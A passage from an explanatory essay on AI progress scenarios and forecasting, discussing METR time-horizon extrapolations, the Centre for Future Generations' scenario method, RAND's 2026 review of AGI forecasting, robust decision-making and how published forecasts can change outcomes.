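Hobbs and colleagues add figures by extending METR's trends in the length of tasks that AI completes half the time. For software, they start from 137 minutes and a doubling time of seven months. The stalled scenario allows one more doubling. In the slow one, each doubling takes 30% longer than the last, and in the accelerating one, 10% less time. These are some of the results for mid-2030:

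| Task | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 4 hours | 2 days | 24 days | Over a month |
| Using websites | 4 minutes | 1 hour | 14 days | Over a month |
| Controlling a simulated robot arm | 3 minutes | 1 hour | 2 days | Over a month |
| Driving without human help | 3 hours | 10 hours | 1 day | 1 day |

The days appear to be 24 hours long. Doubling 137 minutes eight times gives about 585 hours, which is 24 such days, or three and a half months of full-time work.

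Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% cut in each doubling time "relatively arbitrary". They calculate that AI would reach the level of the accelerating scenario in 2027 if each doubling took 30% less time than the last, in 2034 if each took 3% less, and by 2037 if the doubling time stayed constant. The AI Futures Project also used 10% in its first timelines model.

The software figures soon looked low. The paper uses evidence up to October 2025 and came out in February 2026, the month METR measured a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6. That is well above the four hours at which progress stalls in the first scenario. Even on the accelerating curve, going from 137 minutes to 12 hours takes more than a year. METR's change of tasks explains part of the gap, and the low end of the range for Opus 4.6 was five hours. Progress could still stall before 2030, but probably at a higher level than in that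 scenario.

The four scenarios differ mainly in speed, so they are more like four points on one line than like the town's four combinations. The paper adds two variants of each to allow for uneven progress. In "Forgetful AI", progress continues in most areas but memory stays at 3, which keeps social interaction at 2 and problem solving at 3.

### Crossing nine yes-or-no questions

Politics plays a larger part in the five scenarios in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), which range from a plateau in AI's abilities to an intelligence explosion. Their think tank, the Centre for Future Generations, began with 25 factors, kept nine that seemed important for policy and fairly independent of one another, and turned each into a yes-or-no question. One question is whether AI can make AI research at least three times as fast. Another is whether at least 20 countries, including the US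 and China, have signed a binding agreement to restrict the most powerful models.

Nine such questions have 2^9, or 512, combinations of answers. The researchers discarded those they found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten types. For example, they ruled out every combination with an arms race between the US and China but no automated AI research, which removed 128 combinations, a quarter of the total. That exclusion is debatable, because governments that expect automated research might start racing before anyone achieves it.

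Another exclusion seems to be a mistake. The Centre assumes that, without an international agreement, no developer can be a year ahead of all its rivals while the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. But both would be true if a Chinese developer were a year ahead of all its rivals, so the assumption excludes a future that American and European governments would presumably want to consider.

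### Judging a set that can't be scored

Hobbs and colleagues conclude that the evidence is too weak to rule out any of their scenarios. When a set of scenarios has no probabilities attached, events can prove it wrong only by falling outside every scenario, so readers have to judge it in other ways.

Consistency is the easiest thing to check in a scenario set. In the OECD paper's scenario where progress slows, AI can handle science questions that take a person over a month. In the scenario where progress continues, the figure is only "1 month", presumably a misprint. A scenario in which AI does most jobs but investors have lost interest in it would be more seriously inconsistent.

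Coverage means the set includes the futures that would call for different plans. The Centre's set has a gap of this kind, since none of its scenarios has a Chinese leader. A set can also leave out plausible futures deliberately. The Centre dropped worlds where powerful models are freely downloadable but there is no large-scale misuse. It did so because it considered misuse more relevant to policy, not because it thought these worlds were unlikely. Readers who see misuse in every scenario with such models could easily conclude that it is almost certain.

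The most important test of scenarios is whether people make better decisions after using them, and there is little evidence on this. Shell's success in 1973 is a single case, remembered because it went well. In a 2013 experiment, Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf found that scenario planning made people less influenced by how a choice was worded. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that companies or governments do better over several years.

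Scenarios can also make judgement worse. In research for his 2005 book on political forecasting, Tetlock asked experts to imagine in detail how various futures might come about. The detail made these futures seem more likely, and the experts raised their probabilities to a total of well over 100%.

The British government wants departments to use *AI Scenarios 2030*, from its Government Office for Science, as a shared baseline. It could test whether the scenarios help by giving several teams the same policy problem, letting only some of them use the scenarios, and later comparing how well each team's plan would have worked given what happened.

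### RAND's advice to planners

RAND returned to scenario planning in its April 2026 review of AGI forecasting. Sarma and colleagues find that small teams or individuals build the most influential forecasting models, and that independent researchers haven't systematically tried to reproduce the results, look for coding errors or test other assumptions. Some people have checked models informally, such as the physicist who critiqued AI 2027's code, but a single critic provides much less scrutiny than the many competing groups that work on climate models.

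The review also ranks the available signals by robustness:

| Robustness | Signals |
|---|---|
| High | Growth in computing power; capital investment; the shift of forecasts towards earlier dates |
| Medium | Whether scaling laws continue to hold |
| Low | Specific dates for AGI; forecasts of economic effects |

The ratings reflect how consistent and independent the signals are, not how well they have predicted anything. The high rating for the shift in forecasts looks generous, because the review warns that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives. Several groups may therefore have moved their dates because of the same evidence or mistake.

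Since specific dates rank so low, Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use forecasts to decide which scenarios to prepare for. Defence planners, for example, prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Sarma and colleagues also advise governments to choose triggers for reassessing their plans, such as an AI completing software projects that take several weeks, or AI automating more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to revise plans that assume AGI is far away.

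A trigger is useful only if someone can measure it. METR's current tasks are too short to show that AI has reached the first trigger. Anthropic's estimate that Claude does about a quarter of the company's research work is relevant to the second, but the estimate comes from the company's own models.

The review warns against tying fixed responses to such indicators. AI has already passed professional exams and many tests that were expected to stay difficult for years, and policy hardly changed. It argues that officials should respond to different evidence in different areas. Security measures should be based on what AI can do in tests before release, while help for workers can be based on actual job losses. But governments need years to set up retraining and unemployment support, so they have to start before the losses appear.

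Indicators can also go out of date quickly. The review lists FrontierMath among the tests on which AI was still well below expert level, and by September the best score on it had reached 94%.

Language models drafted most of the review's text from the researchers' outlines. The researchers checked and revised the drafts, catching misattributed quotations and references to papers that didn't exist. They saw no consistent bias in the errors but acknowledge that the models may share blind spots, which are harder to find than a false reference. This is a particular concern because the models came from companies whose progress the review assesses.

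### Do plans need probabilities?

A government can't afford to prepare for every plausible future, so it has to decide how much to spend on each. It would usually do this by multiplying the cost of each outcome by its probability. Critics of scenario planning argue that leaving the probabilities out only hides this step. Someone who sees four scenarios side by side may assume that each has a 25% chance. The experts whom Hobbs and colleagues interviewed did not consider the four scenarios equally likely, since the performance they expected in 2030 matched the two middle ones.

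Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed a method called robust decision-making. Analysts test each plan in many futures, often thousands of computer simulations, to find out where it fails, rather than looking for the best plan for the most likely future. One measure of failure is regret, or how much worse a plan turns out than the best plan for the future that occurs.

Suppose a government is deciding how to test AI systems for dangerous abilities. These invented figures give the total cost in billions of dollars, including the damage from dangers it misses:

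| Plan | AI progress stalls | AI progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 20 |
| Start a small team that can expand | 1 | 6 |
| Build a full agency now | 5 | 5 |

If progress accelerates, waiting costs 15 more than the best plan. If it stalls, the agency costs 5 more than the best plan. The small team never costs more than 1 above the best plan, so it has the lowest maximum regret.

The small team also has the lowest expected cost if the chance of acceleration is between about 7% and 80%. An official who puts the chance at 10% and one who puts it at 70% can therefore agree on the plan without settling their dispute, though they still need to know that the probability lies in that range.

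The critics have a better case when planners choose which futures to include. Suppose someone adds a future with superintelligent AI, in which the agency costs 50 and each of the other plans costs 100. The agency now has the lowest maximum regret, whether the chance of this future is 10% or one in a million. Sarma and colleagues describe the same danger in arguments for preparing early, which can justify almost any spending if the imagined catastrophe is bad enough.

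Analysts who use robust decision-making can avoid this by bringing in probabilities at the end. Once they know which conditions would make a plan fail, they ask whether those conditions are likely enough to justify changing the plan. This is usually easier than agreeing on a probability for every future, but it still requires forecasts.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Published forecasts, with or without probabilities, can affect the events they describe, which Sarma and colleagues call reflexivity. A prediction that AGI will arrive soon can attract money and researchers, which may bring it closer, while a pessimistic one can have the opposite effect. Chip makers, for example, used Moore's law as a shared target. Reflexivity also makes capital investment weaker evidence than its high rating suggests, because the companies that spend the most on AI often predict AGI soonest.

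A warning can prevent what it predicts. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that someone will use AI to shut down a power grid by 2028. Electricity companies read this and improve their security, and no attack succeeds. Her Brier score is 0.36, worse than the 0.25 she would have received for saying 50%, even though she may have been right about what would have happened without the warning. But her claim that the warning worked isn't enough on its own, because anyone whose forecast failed could say the same.

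People may react to a forecast in ways that change the outcome. Forecasters can reduce this problem by stating in advance what response they are assuming. For example, they could give one probability of an attack if AI companies keep their current security and another if the companies improve it. Only one of these conditions can occur, so the other forecast remains untested. Forecasters could also deposit some forecasts with a third party who keeps them secret until the date has passed. These are fairer to score because nobody could react to them, but a secret warning can't help anyone prepare.
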